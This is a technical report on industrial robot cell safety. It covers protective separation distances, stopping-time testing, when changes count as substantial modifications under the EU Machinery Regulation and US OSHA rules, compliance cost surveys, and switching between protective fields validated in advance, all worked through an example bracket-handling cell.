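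The bracket that is 20 cm longer also moves the edge of the field out by 20 cm. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and any attached part in the space a stopping robot may sweep through, so the integrator must measure S from the tip of the bracket. The tip moves faster too, because it is further from the joint the robot turns around. If the distance from joint to tip grows from 1.8 to 2 m, the tip speed rises from 1.5 to 1.67 m/s and S grows by another 4 cm.

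### What an oversized field costs

Kim and colleagues estimated how much a simple fixed zone would slow production in their motor factory. They recorded human and robot movements during the production of ten motors, then replayed the data under different safety rules. Stopping whenever anything came within a fixed 0.2 m of the table increased production time by 23% compared with never slowing or stopping. With a zone recalculated from the robot's speed, the increase was 11%.

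The comparison covers only about half an hour of production at one station. The 0.2 m margin would also be far too small for the bracket cell, because someone walking at 1.6 m/s crosses it in an eighth of a second. The ratio between the two results is therefore more informative than the size of the zone.

Bajrami and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Stuttgart, used a camera to record where people stood at two working cells over several shifts. The operators spent most of their time in a compact area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone. For one cell, the researchers found the safety distance could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 m, about 17%. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, although confidentiality agreements kept most of the data unpublished.

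A rarely visited patch of floor still needs protection, because the robot takes just as long to stop when someone does walk there. Records of where people stand are useful for choosing the robot's speed. A larger field lets the robot move faster, but more people walk into it, and each one causes a stop and a restart. A smaller field avoids some of these stops but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. In the bracket cell, a 1 m field would limit the robot to about 1.03 m/s. Whether the smaller field increases output depends on how many people walk past, which the integrator usually doesn't know at commissioning.

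### Measuring how a robot stops

The stopping time and braking distance depend on the robot's speed, its load and how far its arm is extended. To measure them in the finished cell, a technician can attach a position sensor to the robot, run it at full speed with the heaviest part, trip the scanner and record the robot's movement until it stops. According to Pilz, the integrator must use the highest of ten measurements for T. On new machinery, the integrator may instead calculate T by adding the response time of the safety devices, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance.

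Ten measurements aren't enough to establish the maximum stopping time. If stopping times vary randomly from one stop to the next, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the eleventh stop will take longer than all of the first ten. The integrator therefore needs to add an allowance to the highest measured value, especially if the ten results vary widely.

The test must also use the same stopping time as the calculation. The specification for the bracket cell's stop function allows 0.5 seconds from detection to standstill, but the 1.32 m field assumes 0.4 seconds. A robot that took the full 0.5 seconds would pass the test but need a field of about 1.55 m. The integrator should either tighten the limit to 0.4 seconds or base the field on 0.5 seconds.

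The stopping time also depends on the type of stop. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) describes the main categories. In a category 0 stop, the robot loses power immediately and each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the robot may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the motors help slow the robot, and the power goes off once it stands still. The paper also reports that the stops available on three commercial robots did not exactly match the standard categories. On one of them, the UR10e, an external sensor could not trigger a category 0 stop. The calculation needs the stopping time for the stop that the scanner actually triggers, so the technician has to test that stop.

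Robot makers publish their own measurements of stopping time and distance. Epson's *Appendix C* graphs both for different loads on each model, but the graphs apply only to the acceleration setting Epson used, with all other settings at their defaults. Someone who changes the acceleration to speed up production can no longer rely on them.

A safety function that limits the stopping time could prevent the problem with the heavier part. If the integrator sets the limit to 0.3 seconds, the function keeps the robot to speeds from which it can stop within that time. With the heavier part, the maximum speed is 0.75 m/s, which reduces S to 1.13 m, so the existing field is deep enough. However, the function depends on the payload setting. If nobody updates it when the part changes, the controller may overestimate how quickly the robot can stop.

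Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did much of the early work on applying the formula. In 2017, Jeremy Marvel and Richard Norcross examined the ISO/TS 15066 version term by term and reported tests of it. Their paper is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the current standards. Common test methods have been slow to develop. StandICT.eu lists *RIA TR R15.1006-202X*, an American technical report on validating separation distances in SSM, as still under development.

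### Where the assumptions can fail

The assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, about 5.8 km/h, is brisk. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, describes its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone who jogs into the bracket cell at 3 m/s would need a field of 1.88 m. With the 1.32 m field, they could reach the robot while it was still moving at about 0.4 m/s, even if the sensor detected them right at the field's edge.

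Assuming a lower walking speed makes the calculated zone much smaller. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small, and takes the robot's stopping time from a datasheet. With uniform braking, its values give a distance S of about 0.35 m, compared with about 0.53 m at 1.6 m/s. A lower speed may be reasonable where furniture prevents people from walking quickly, but the integrator should have evidence for it, because doubling the assumed speed in this example increases S by about half.

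The formula can also be too cautious, because it assumes that the person walks straight at the robot the whole time it is stopping, though most people turn, slow down or walk past. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the classical implementation of SSM likewise assumes an approach at constant speed. But the paper warns against relying only on the current gap between person and robot, which can shrink considerably while the robot brakes.

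Robot speed also needs care, because the robot may still be accelerating when the operator enters. If it is accelerating at 5 m/s², it gains 0.5 m/s during the reaction time and brakes from 2 m/s instead of 1.5, so S is about 1.68 m. The integrator can rule this out with a safety function that limits the speed to 1.5 m/s. A limit set only in the production program is not enough, because the next program may run the robot faster.

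The scanner in the bracket cell detects only the operator's shins, so the safety zone needs a large allowance for how far the operator can reach beyond them. For a horizontal field, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 set this allowance at 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the height of the scanning plane, with a minimum of 850 mm. At a height of 300 mm, the allowance is 1,080 mm. The 0.3 m in the example is therefore much too small for a real scanner at shin height, and the field for the fast swing would have to be at least 2.1 m deep. The differences in depth between the three cases stay the same, because the allowance doesn't depend on the robot's speed or braking.

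A person may also reach over the top beam of a light curtain. ISO 13855 requires the integrator to check for reaching over, through, around and under a safeguard, and to use the largest of the resulting distances. If the factory later puts a platform in front of the curtain, people standing on it can reach further over the top beam, and the old distance may no longer be enough.

The formula also assumes that the sensor can see the person at the edge of the field. A cart that rolls into the bracket cell's protective field isn't a problem, because the scanner can't tell it from a person and stops the robot. But a fixed post that the integrator has excluded from the field casts a shadow in which a person could stand unseen. A system that distinguishes people from carts has the same problem behind every cart it ignores. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues stress in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring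 into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* that such a system must track everyone who enters, and do so in time for the robot to react fully. If someone steps out from behind a cart 0.8 m from the robot, the calculated distance of 1.32 m doesn't protect them.

Brakes wear even if the factory never changes the product. Worn brakes could reduce the deceleration to the 4 m/s² mentioned earlier as easily as a heavier part could, which would make the field 17 cm too short. The checksum would still match, so the factory has to repeat the stopping test from time to time to detect the wear.

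## Which changes need new approval, and what that costs

When a factory changes the bracket cell, someone has to check whether the safeguards are still adequate. In the European Union, if the change is a "substantial modification", whoever makes it also becomes the cell's legal manufacturer, with the same duties as the firm that built it. EU machinery law will define that term for the first time from 20 January 2027.

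### What counts as a substantial modification

The definition is in Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It covers changes to a machine that is already on the market or in use. The change can be physical or digital, so a new program can qualify as well as a new gripper. It is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

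- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either a new guard or protective device that the existing safety control system can't handle without modification, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Because of the last condition, many changes that affect safety don't count as substantial. Suppose a change to the bracket cell lets the arm reach a place that people can get to from the side. If the factory closes the gap with a fixed steel panel, the safety controller needs no modification, so the change isn't substantial. If the factory fits a light curtain instead, someone has to connect it to the safety controller and change the logic, so the change probably is substantial. The factory could argue that the hazard didn't *require* a light curtain, because a panel would have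 been enough. The wording allows that argument, but it is unclear whether a court would accept it.

The recitals, which explain the purpose of the law, are looser. Recital 26 describes a modification as substantial when "new significant protective measures are required", without mentioning the control system. It excludes repairs and maintenance that don't affect the machine's compliance.

The old Directive does not define substantial modification. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Machinery regulation gets an update* calls modification a grey area that left machine owners to reach their own conclusions. Germany's labour ministry published an interpretation paper in 2000 to fill the gap, and replaced it in 2015. The working group behind the 2015 paper included regional authorities, accident insurers and the engineering industry's association, according to the English version, BMAS's *Substantial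 modification to machinery*. The accident insurers reprinted the paper as recently as 2023 in DGUV's *Wesentliche Veränderungen von Produkten*. The new Regulation applies directly in every member state, so its definition will take precedence over national papers like this one.

Someone who substantially modifies a machine has to assess its conformity again, compile technical documentation and keep it for ten years, provide instructions, and attach the CE mark. They also sign a new declaration of conformity on their "sole responsibility". An ordinary robot cell still doesn't need an outside inspector, because the Regulation's stricter procedures don't cover robot cells, although they would cover a safety function based on self-evolving machine learning. If the risk assessment shows that the modification affects only one machine in a larger assembly, the new duties cover only that machine,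 and nobody has to repeat tests on the rest.

Substantially modifying an older cell can be expensive. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that machinery placed on the market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the old Directive. But Article 18 of the Regulation requires whoever substantially modifies a machine to declare that it meets the Regulation. On this wording, a factory that substantially modifies a 2015 cell in 2027 must bring the affected machine up to the new requirements. These include protecting safety software and settings against corruption and recording any intervention in them, which an old safety controller may not be able to do.

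Employers still have legal duties when a change isn't substantial. A separate law, Directive 2009/104/EC, requires them to keep work equipment safe throughout its working life and to have a competent person inspect it after modifications that could make it unsafe.

### Six changes to the bracket cell

The table applies these rules to six changes, assuming the integrator planned for none of them. If a change isn't substantial, the Regulation doesn't require a new declaration, and the only signature is on the factory's own record of the assessment and tests.

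| Change | Reassess | Retest | Who signs | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New path inside existing limits | Places where the arm could trap someone | The path at reduced speed, and the stop if the arm extends further than before | Factory | Usually not |
| Heavier part | Field size, grip, strength of the supports | The stop with the new part, and the grip without air pressure | Factory, using the integrator's data | Only if the cell needs reinforcement or a new protective device |
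| Sharper gripper | Contact during production, set-up and maintenance | Contact pressure, if the cell permits contact | Factory or integrator | Usually not behind a scanner, possibly where the cell permits contact |
| Fixture 30 cm closer to the operator | Field position, gaps, the scanner's view | Field edge, and the stop in the new position | Factory or integrator | Only if it needs a new protective device or extra anchoring |
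| Smaller protective field | Protective separation distance | Field edge, speed limit and stop | Someone authorised to change safety settings | Usually not, even if it is dangerous |
| Added mobile robot | The whole loading area | Stops across both machines, and loss of radio contact | Whoever combines the machines, as manufacturer | Very likely, unless the result is a new machine |

The new path is the easiest case if safety functions limit the arm's speed and the space it can enter. The protective field is then already large enough for any path within those limits, unless the new path extends the arm to a position where it takes longer to stop. The main remaining risk is to the technician who teaches the path from inside the cell. If the old path kept the arm 30 cm from the fixture and the new one passes within 5 cm, the arm could trap the technician's hand, even at reduced speed.

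Whether a heavier part makes for a substantial change depends on how the factory compensates for it. In the earlier example, a part that halved the robot's deceleration increased the necessary depth of the field from 1.32 to 2.02 m. Slowing the robot to 0.92 m/s or deepening the field only changes settings and adds no protective device, so neither makes the change substantial. But if an aisle runs 1.5 m from the robot and the factory can't accept a slower cycle, it may need an additional light curtain, which would probably make the change substantial. Reinforcing the robot's base to carry the load would also do so, because the Regulation mentions stability and strength separately, without reference to the control system. The option with the least legal burden may therefore be the one that slows production most.

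Replacing the gripper reopens the risk assessment, which DGUV notes must cover the complete machine, including the tool. In the bracket cell, the scanner should stop the arm before it touches anyone, so sharper fingers on the new gripper would mostly endanger people who clean or repair it.

Sharpness would matter much more if the cell used power and force limiting (PFL). A force of 100 newtons over 4 cm² of skin produces a pressure of 25 N/cm². If the new fingers touch only 0.5 cm², the same force produces 200 N/cm². A test that measured only force would not detect the increase. IBF Solutions notes that the pressure limits in the 2025 standard are particularly important for sharp edges. The factory could lower the pressure by rounding the fingers or slowing the arm. If neither was enough and it had to add a scanner, the change would probably be substantial.

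If the fixture moves 30 cm towards the operator, the arm reaches 30 cm further, so the edge of the field has to move out by at least that much. The arm may also take longer to stop when it is more extended. Someone also has to walk around the new layout, because the fixture could block part of the scanner's view or leave a narrow gap next to the fence. If there is enough floor space, the change requires a new field, a new checksum and a repeated test. Otherwise the factory has the same choice as with the heavier part.

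The smaller protective field is the most troubling case. Suppose a production manager reduces the field's depth from 1.32 to 1 m because passers-by keep stopping the robot. This is safe if a safety function also limits the robot to about 1.03 m/s. If the robot keeps moving at 1.5 m/s, it could still be travelling at up to 0.8 m/s when it reaches someone who walks in. This clearly increases the risk, but restoring the old setting would fix it. Since neither version of the change requires an additional guard or protective device, neither seems to be a substantial modification. The factory would still be breaking the rules on work equipment if it ran the cell at 1.5 m/s with the smaller field.

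The last change adds a mobile robot, a small driverless vehicle that brings raw brackets to the fixture. It could crush someone against the fixture, and the scanner can't distinguish it from a person, so the arm would stop at every delivery. The factory might want the safety controller to ignore the vehicle, but it would then need another way to detect a person walking in beside it. Together, the new hazard, new sensor and new safety logic closely fit the definition of a substantial modification.

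It could also create a new machine. The Regulation treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole towards the same end. A vehicle that exchanges signals with the arm and delivers brackets on demand probably meets this description, while one that just parks nearby for a person to unload probably doesn't. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, factories often link machines without realising that the result needs its own mark. In a combined machine, the emergency stop must stop all related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running, and a lost radio connection must not create a hazard.

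### Planning changes in advance

An integrator can keep many later changes outside the definition by planning for them. The Regulation allows this. It defines a machine's lifetime to include physical and digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees, and under recital 32, manufacturers should assess software updates they already expect when they sell the machine.

For the bracket cell, the integrator could plan for brackets that are up to 20 cm longer and reduce the robot's deceleration from 5 m/s² to no less than 4 m/s². If a safety function also limits the tip of the longer bracket to 1.5 m/s, the field would begin about 1.69 m from the tip of the short bracket under the earlier assumptions, instead of 1.32 m. The integrator would list in the instructions the permitted lengths and weights, the payload setting for each, and the tests to repeat. The factory could then introduce a new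 bracket within this range without becoming the manufacturer. However, the field would be 37 cm deeper than the short bracket needs, so people who are in no danger would stop the robot more often.

The integrator can also plan for new equipment. If it expects the factory to add a second light curtain in a few years, it can provide a spare input on the safety controller, with logic it has already tested. The existing control system could then handle the new curtain without modification, and the manufacturer would have planned the change. Either fact should keep the change from being substantial, unless the change affects the cell's stability or strength.

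Planning for later changes helps only as far as the integrator's risk assessment supports it, because the integrator is responsible for the whole range of uses it permits. If its instructions let the factory fit any gripper and handle any part, the integrator would literally have foreseen every gripper and part. But it would also have to show that the cell is safe with all of them, including grippers that don't exist yet. It can't assess those, so its declaration of conformity would have no basis.

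The word "foreseen" is also a problem because manufacturers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If an integrator's risk assessment warns that someone might add a homemade loading device to save time, the integrator has literally foreseen that modification. Whoever makes it would then escape the manufacturer's duties because of the warning, which can't be the intention. A more sensible reading is that the manufacturer must have both foreseen and permitted the change, but the definition doesn't mention permission.

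The definition also doesn't specify when the manufacturer must have foreseen the change, but Recital 32 refers to updates that the manufacturer foresees when it places the machine on the market or puts it into service. It would therefore be risky for a factory to rely on a letter, written years later, in which the integrator declares that it had foreseen a change. A factory that builds a cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so it can plan for later changes itself, but it should record the plan before the cell goes into operation.

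Annex III of the Regulation also restricts changes to safety settings. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may then modify settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. A protective field can still change size, but the manufacturer has to decide in advance how far it may change and show that every permitted size is safe under the conditions in which the cell uses it.

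There is no official guidance on these questions yet. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, and IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that one of the drafting groups is working on substantial modification. The Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, but these cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The guide won't be binding. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe it as purely supportive. In a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

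### Whether the robot standard keeps its legal status

Integrators don't have to follow ISO 10218, but following it can make the legal work easier. If the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity, and they call a standard with this status a harmonised standard.

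The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave this status to both parts of EN ISO 10218:2025, the European edition, on 7 September 2026. It also lists the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning scanners and light curtains. But these listings are under the old Directive, and the decision repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, so the new robot standard will have been on it for only 135 days.

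The listing doesn't carry over automatically, because the Commission needs to publish a new list under the Regulation. To prepare it, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been comparing existing standards with the new or significantly different requirements. According to the minutes of the April meeting, the comparison covered around 670 standards and was nearly complete. In *New Machinery Regulation*, last updated on 21 October 2026, IBF Solutions expected the first list to be published before the end of the year and to include the vast majority of current standards.

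EN ISO 10218:2025 will probably be among them, but possibly with restrictions. The Commission has given an example of such restrictions for a standard on two-roll mills, which process plastics and rubber. The example restricts the presumption of conformity for protection against corruption, the reliability of control systems and the risks of moving parts. Similar restrictions would leave most of the robot standard's status intact, but an integrator would need other evidence for the restricted requirements. The first two are directly relevant to changes to safety settings.

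If the list is late or omits the robot standard, integrators may still use the standard, but they would have to show for themselves that it satisfies each legal requirement. They still wouldn't need an outside inspector for an ordinary cell. Makers of scanners and safety controllers would have a bigger problem, because they may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments. Certificates issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire, but the minutes suggest that some products will need a supplementary certificate for cybersecurity. An integrator who replaces a scanner in 2027 should therefore check which requirements its certificate covers.

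The revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for risk assessment, may also face problems. At the April meeting, France argued that the draft conflicts with the Regulation by allowing alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. Others objected that physical guards shouldn't be the only solution, and the group agreed that the draft needs improvement. The outcome could matter to factories that want to replace fences with sensors.

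### The same changes in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark for robot cells. Federal workplace law holds the employer responsible for a cell's safety both before and after a change, so it doesn't treat a factory that modifies a cell as the cell's manufacturer. For all six changes, the factory would have to make sure the cell is safe, but it wouldn't have to sign a new declaration of conformity.

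OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots. Its general rule on machine guarding, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect people from moving parts and similar hazards. Another rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires them to disconnect machines from their energy sources and lock them off during servicing, with exceptions such as when a technician needs power to test or position the machine. Servicing includes setting up, adjusting and modifying a machine, so this rule is especially relevant to factories that change their cells often. Most of the deaths in Layne's count of US robot fatalities happened during maintenance.

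Where no specific rule applies, the General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American adoption of the new ISO 10218, is voluntary, but OSHA can use such standards as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it. A factory that shrinks the protective field without calculating the separation distance would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known about the danger.

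The technical work is therefore much the same as in Europe. The main difference is that a European factory has to decide in advance whether a change makes it a manufacturer, while an American factory may learn only after an inspection or an accident whether its reassessment was good enough.

American liability law gives integrators their own reason to be careful about approving changes in advance. Workers' compensation usually prevents injured employees from suing their employer, so they may sue the robot maker or the integrator instead. In many states, these companies can defend themselves by showing that someone substantially altered the product after the sale. An integrator that approves a wide range of changes in advance may weaken this defence, because the factory can then argue that it used the cell as intended.

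### What the surveys show about cost

The most quoted cost figure comes from Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), which surveyed and interviewed 203 experts across Europe in winter 2024. Its summary states that safety compliance accounts for 20% of the engineering costs of robot applications. This is based on a narrower claim by interviewed experts, who reported that compliance can take more than 20% of the engineering effort for fenceless applications in large companies. Most of this effort goes into assessing and reducing risks. The figure is the experts' estimate and doesn't come from project accounts.

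It also covers building an application, not changing it later, when safety work's share could be much higher. Suppose a technician needs four hours to program a new path and eight hours to reassess and test the cell. Safety work is then two thirds of the total. A factory that makes such a change once a week, 50 weeks a year, spends 400 hours a year on safety work. These numbers are invented, and the Fraunhofer survey includes no comparable data, which a factory would need to decide how often to change its cells.

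Another widely quoted result is that 53% of participants find current safety technology inadequate for fenceless robots, but this covers only participants with experience of risk assessment. Fraunhofer IPA doesn't say next to the result how many there were, but the two charts on the same page are based on 96 and 64 answers, so it may well be fewer than a hundred. Their reasons include limited awareness of the surroundings, difficulties with parts and tools, and poor economic feasibility, so "inadequate" can mean that a safe solution exists but costs too much.

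Only 50 people answered the questions about risk assessment. Of these, 72% reported problems with data and tools, 66% with processes and integration, and 60% with people and knowledge. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for each figure, so the order of the three doesn't mean much. The participants also weren't a random sample. Only 11 of those who named their industry worked for system integrators, the companies that approve most cells, and more than half of the participants came from companies with over 1,000 employees.

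In one question with 110 answers, 55% of participants thought that smart software tools could halve the effort of risk assessment, and 41% expected the same for deployment and integration. Fraunhofer IPA has an interest in this result because it develops such methods, including the camera-based sizing of protective fields that Bajrami and colleagues tested. If compliance takes 20% of the engineering effort on a new cell and software halves that share, the total effort falls by only 10%. With the invented figures for a new path, it would fall by a third.

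A 2025 study of German integrators found that 75% believe safety standards limit the performance of their robots. A rule that makes a robot slow down near people limits its performance by design, so this figure doesn't show that the rule is too strict. It also doesn't separate the cost of keeping a robot slow from the cost of approving a change, and a simpler approval process would reduce only the second.

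### What goes beyond the legal minimum

If a new path stays inside existing limits, the rules only require someone to review the risk assessment, test whatever the change could have affected and record the result. EU law doesn't require a new declaration, an outside inspector or repeated tests of the gate interlock and other safeguards that the path can't affect. A factory that treats the new path as a completely new approval does most of that work by choice.

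That choice can still be reasonable. The person who approves a change gains little if production rises by 5%, but may have to answer to investigators if somebody gets hurt. Under the Regulation, member states can introduce criminal penalties for serious infringements. It is also sometimes unclear whether a change is substantial, and a factory that misjudges this may run a cell without a valid declaration. A cautious company might therefore hire an outside assessor or refuse the change. Fraunhofer researchers also met with reluctance in a field trial.

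Industry guides can reduce some of this uncertainty. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a guide from the Dutch technology industry association FME, has a flowchart with separate branches for repairs, substantial modifications and digital modifications, and sets out who is responsible in each case. A flowchart like this is useful for the sharper gripper or the moved fixture, but it can't settle what "foreseen" means.

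A lack of qualified people adds to the cost. About 30 participants in the Fraunhofer survey reported problems with people and knowledge, including a shortage of experts and high hiring costs. Part 2 of ISO 10218 alone is now more than 250 pages long, according to IBF Solutions, and a small factory may have nobody who knows it well. If the tests for a new bracket take two hours but the integrator's engineer isn't available for three weeks, the delay costs far more than the tests. The factory may have nobody else who can do the work, although no rule requires it to wait for that particular engineer.

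None of the surveys measured how much of the cost comes from each of these causes, which would be useful to know because they have different remedies. Training and better tools help with the staff shortage, while clear instructions from the integrator reduce unnecessary caution. Some of the experts Fraunhofer interviewed asked instead for a pragmatic approach based on likely human behaviour rather than theoretical scenarios. Depending on what they mean, this could weaken protection, since the law requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.

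A factory can avoid part of the cost by asking the integrator, when it orders the cell, to specify which changes the factory's staff may make and which tests they must repeat each time. The integrator will probably charge for the extra analysis and may refuse to include some changes. But before the factory accepts an order for a longer bracket, it will know whether it can start production within a day or has to arrange a new assessment first.

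## Switching between zones validated in advance

The most cautious way to let a cell vary is to approve several versions of its safety settings together. During commissioning, the integrator calculates, tests and stores alternative protective fields, speed limits and robot workspaces. A signal then selects among them while the cell runs, and no controller calculates a new boundary. In the bracket cell, the scanner could use the 1.32 m field while the arm swings towards the fixture and the 0.57 m field while it holds a bracket against the brush.

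The approval fixes every stored setting and the conditions under which each one is active. After approval, only the choice among these settings may vary. The integrator is responsible for all the stored settings and the switching between them, and the factory is responsible for using only the parts, tools and layouts that the settings cover.

### How a scanner changes its field

In SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016), a field set is a group of fields that the scanner monitors at the same time, such as a protective field and its warning field. A monitoring case links a field set to one machine state, which the control system signals through the scanner's inputs. The bracket cell needs two monitoring cases, one for swinging and one for brushing.

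The arm must never move fast while the small field is active, so the order of events matters. When the arm arrives at the brush, a suitable sequence is:

1. The arm slows to 0.25 m/s, and the production program requests the small field.
2. The safety controller activates a speed limit of 0.25 m/s.
3. The scanner switches to the 0.57 m field.

When the arm leaves the brush, the scanner has to switch to the 1.32 m field before the arm speeds up. The safety controller lifts the speed limit only once the scanner has found this field empty. Someone standing 1 m away is outside the small field but inside the large one, so the arm has to stop instead of speeding up towards them. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025) warns that a person may already be in the new field when the scanner switches.

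Switching late to the large field can be dangerous, while switching late to the small one only causes unnecessary stops. According to the S3000 manual, integrators should add up the delays and trigger the switch that much earlier. Relays typically need an allowance of 30 to 150 milliseconds, and independent sensors 130 to 480. If the signal comes through another device, the integrator adds half of the slowest device's basic response time, plus 20 milliseconds if an external output stops the machine. For example, 120 milliseconds for a relay, half of a 60-millisecond response time and 20 milliseconds for an external output add up to 170 milliseconds.

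If the bracket robot accelerated at 5 m/s² during that time, it would reach 1.1 m/s. It would then need a field of about 1.04 m, but the scanner would still be monitoring only 0.57 m. The speed limit in the sequence above prevents this by keeping the arm from accelerating until the switch is complete.

Some machines move from one hazardous area to another instead of changing speed. SICK's example is a gantry robot, which travels along an overhead beam between a left and a right area. The scanner has to switch fields before the robot crosses over, and the two fields must overlap so that protection is never interrupted. If the robot's pace varies too much to time the switch exactly, the scanner can temporarily monitor both areas.

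### When the selecting signal is wrong

A signal that wrongly selects a small field can do as much harm as a scanner that fails to detect a leg. SICK therefore requires the parts that switch the field to reach the same safety level as the stop, often PL d. An ordinary output from the production controller isn't enough. To select a field by position, the integrator needs two independently wired sources, such as two position switches, and has to include both in the PFH calculation for the safety function.

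The wiring can be arranged so that the scanner detects many faults. In one scheme, each selecting signal uses two wires that must carry opposite values. If both carry the same value, for example because one has broken, the scanner switches its safety outputs off and the robot stops. A break in a wire that should be carrying no voltage may go unnoticed until the next change of field.

A signal can also be valid but wrong. If someone connects the two monitoring cases the wrong way round, the scanner receives a valid request for the small field while the arm is swinging. The S3000 can check whether monitoring cases follow a permitted order, which helps in a process with five stages. But the bracket cell only alternates between two cases, so every change follows the permitted order and the check can't catch one that comes at the wrong moment.

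Linking the field to the speed limit gives better protection. If the safety controller must activate the 0.25 m/s limit before it allows the small field, a false request in mid-swing stops the arm because it is moving faster than the limit. The integrator should test a false request during validation, along with a broken wire and a late signal.

### Fields on mobile robots

Driverless vehicles already switch fields according to their speed and direction. SICK gives an example with one monitoring case for standstill and three for forward speeds of up to 50, 100 and 200 cm/s. The scanner stops the vehicle if its speed falls outside all the configured ranges, so the configuration also acts as a speed limit.

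Two sensors on the wheels measure the speed. The wheels turn at different rates in a bend, so the integrator can permit a difference of up to 45%. Above 30 cm/s, the difference may exceed the permitted value for at most 20 seconds before the scanner locks the vehicle in a safe state. If the sensors report opposite directions, the limit is 0.4 seconds. The scanner uses the higher of the two speeds, so one sensor that reads too low doesn't shrink the field.

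According to ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, an overview of the standard for driverless industrial trucks, a truck's brakes should be able to stop it within the range of its personnel detection. SICK adds 10 cm to the stopping distance for general measurement error, and another 15 cm for a vehicle with ground clearance so low that its wheels or frame could injure a foot. With both allowances, a vehicle that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s² needs a detection field about 0.53 m long at 0.5 m/s and 2.85 m long at 2 m/s.

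Each field has to suit the highest speed in its range. At 1.01 m/s, the vehicle needs a field of only 1.06 m but already uses the 2.85 m one, so it may stop for people who are well away from its path. Narrower speed ranges would reduce this excess, but the integrator has to calculate and test a field for each one.

SICK's calculation for vehicles also assumes that people notice the vehicle and stand still, whereas the one for the bracket cell assumes that the operator keeps walking towards the arm. The field a mobile robot uses for driving could therefore be much too small once it parks at a machine and starts working with an arm. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the arm's application but excludes the hazards of a moving platform, so an integrator has to combine it with other standards.

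### Limits on where the arm can go

Integrators can also restrict the robot's workspace. ABB's *Limiting devices for industrial robot cells* distinguishes the maximum space, which the robot can reach with its tool and workpiece, from the operating space, which the program uses. The operating space isn't a safe limit, because a programming error could take the arm outside it. The restricted space is the part of the maximum space that a safety measure confines the robot to.

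ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) lists mechanical, electromechanical, software-based and dynamic limits. A mechanical limit can be a steel block that stops a joint. With a software-based limit, the control system works out the arm's position from sensors in its joints and stops it at a stored boundary. A dynamic limit can change while the robot is working. The 2011 edition used the term "safety-rated soft axis and space limiting". According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new edition treats software-controlled zones as full safety functions and allows them to respond to changes in configuration or operating conditions.

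Dynamic limits would be useful if the bracket cell had two fixtures. While the operator loads the left one, the limit keeps the arm on the right and the scanner monitors only the right-hand area, so the arm doesn't have to stop for loading. Before the arm may cross to the left, the scanner has to start monitoring that side and find it empty.

Robot makers already offer zones of this kind. Doosan Robotics' *Space Limit* describes boundaries that the integrator can apply to the whole robot or only to the tool centre point, a reference point on the tool. Using only the tool centre point can be risky with long parts, since a bracket that extends 20 cm past it can cross the boundary without triggering a stop. The robot also brakes only after it has crossed the boundary. At 1.5 m/s, the robot holding the bracket would travel some distance before the brakes act and another 0.23 m while braking,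 so the integrator has to set the boundary back to allow for both.

On the Doosan robot, a safety input can switch a zone on, and the zone's limit is disabled when the input is off. A lost signal could therefore remove the limit while someone is relying on it. The integrator should make sure that a missing signal stops the robot, or that a permanent limit, safe by itself, stays active.

### From sixty variants to twelve tests

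Suppose the factory wants to use the bracket cell with 4 grippers, 5 parts and 3 fixture positions. That makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. If a full set of tests takes two hours for each combination, testing them all takes 120 hours, or three working weeks. A sixth part would add 12 combinations, and a second speed setting would double the total.

The integrator can first remove combinations that make no sense. If each gripper fits only two of the parts, 24 combinations remain. But the cell has to prevent the other 36, for example with a coded connector on each gripper and a sensor that identifies the part. The integrator has to consider foreseeable misuse, and without such measures someone will eventually try one of the excluded combinations.

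A bigger saving comes from finding the worst case for each hazard. The table shows how this might work for all 60 combinations.

| Hazard | What makes it worse | Tests |
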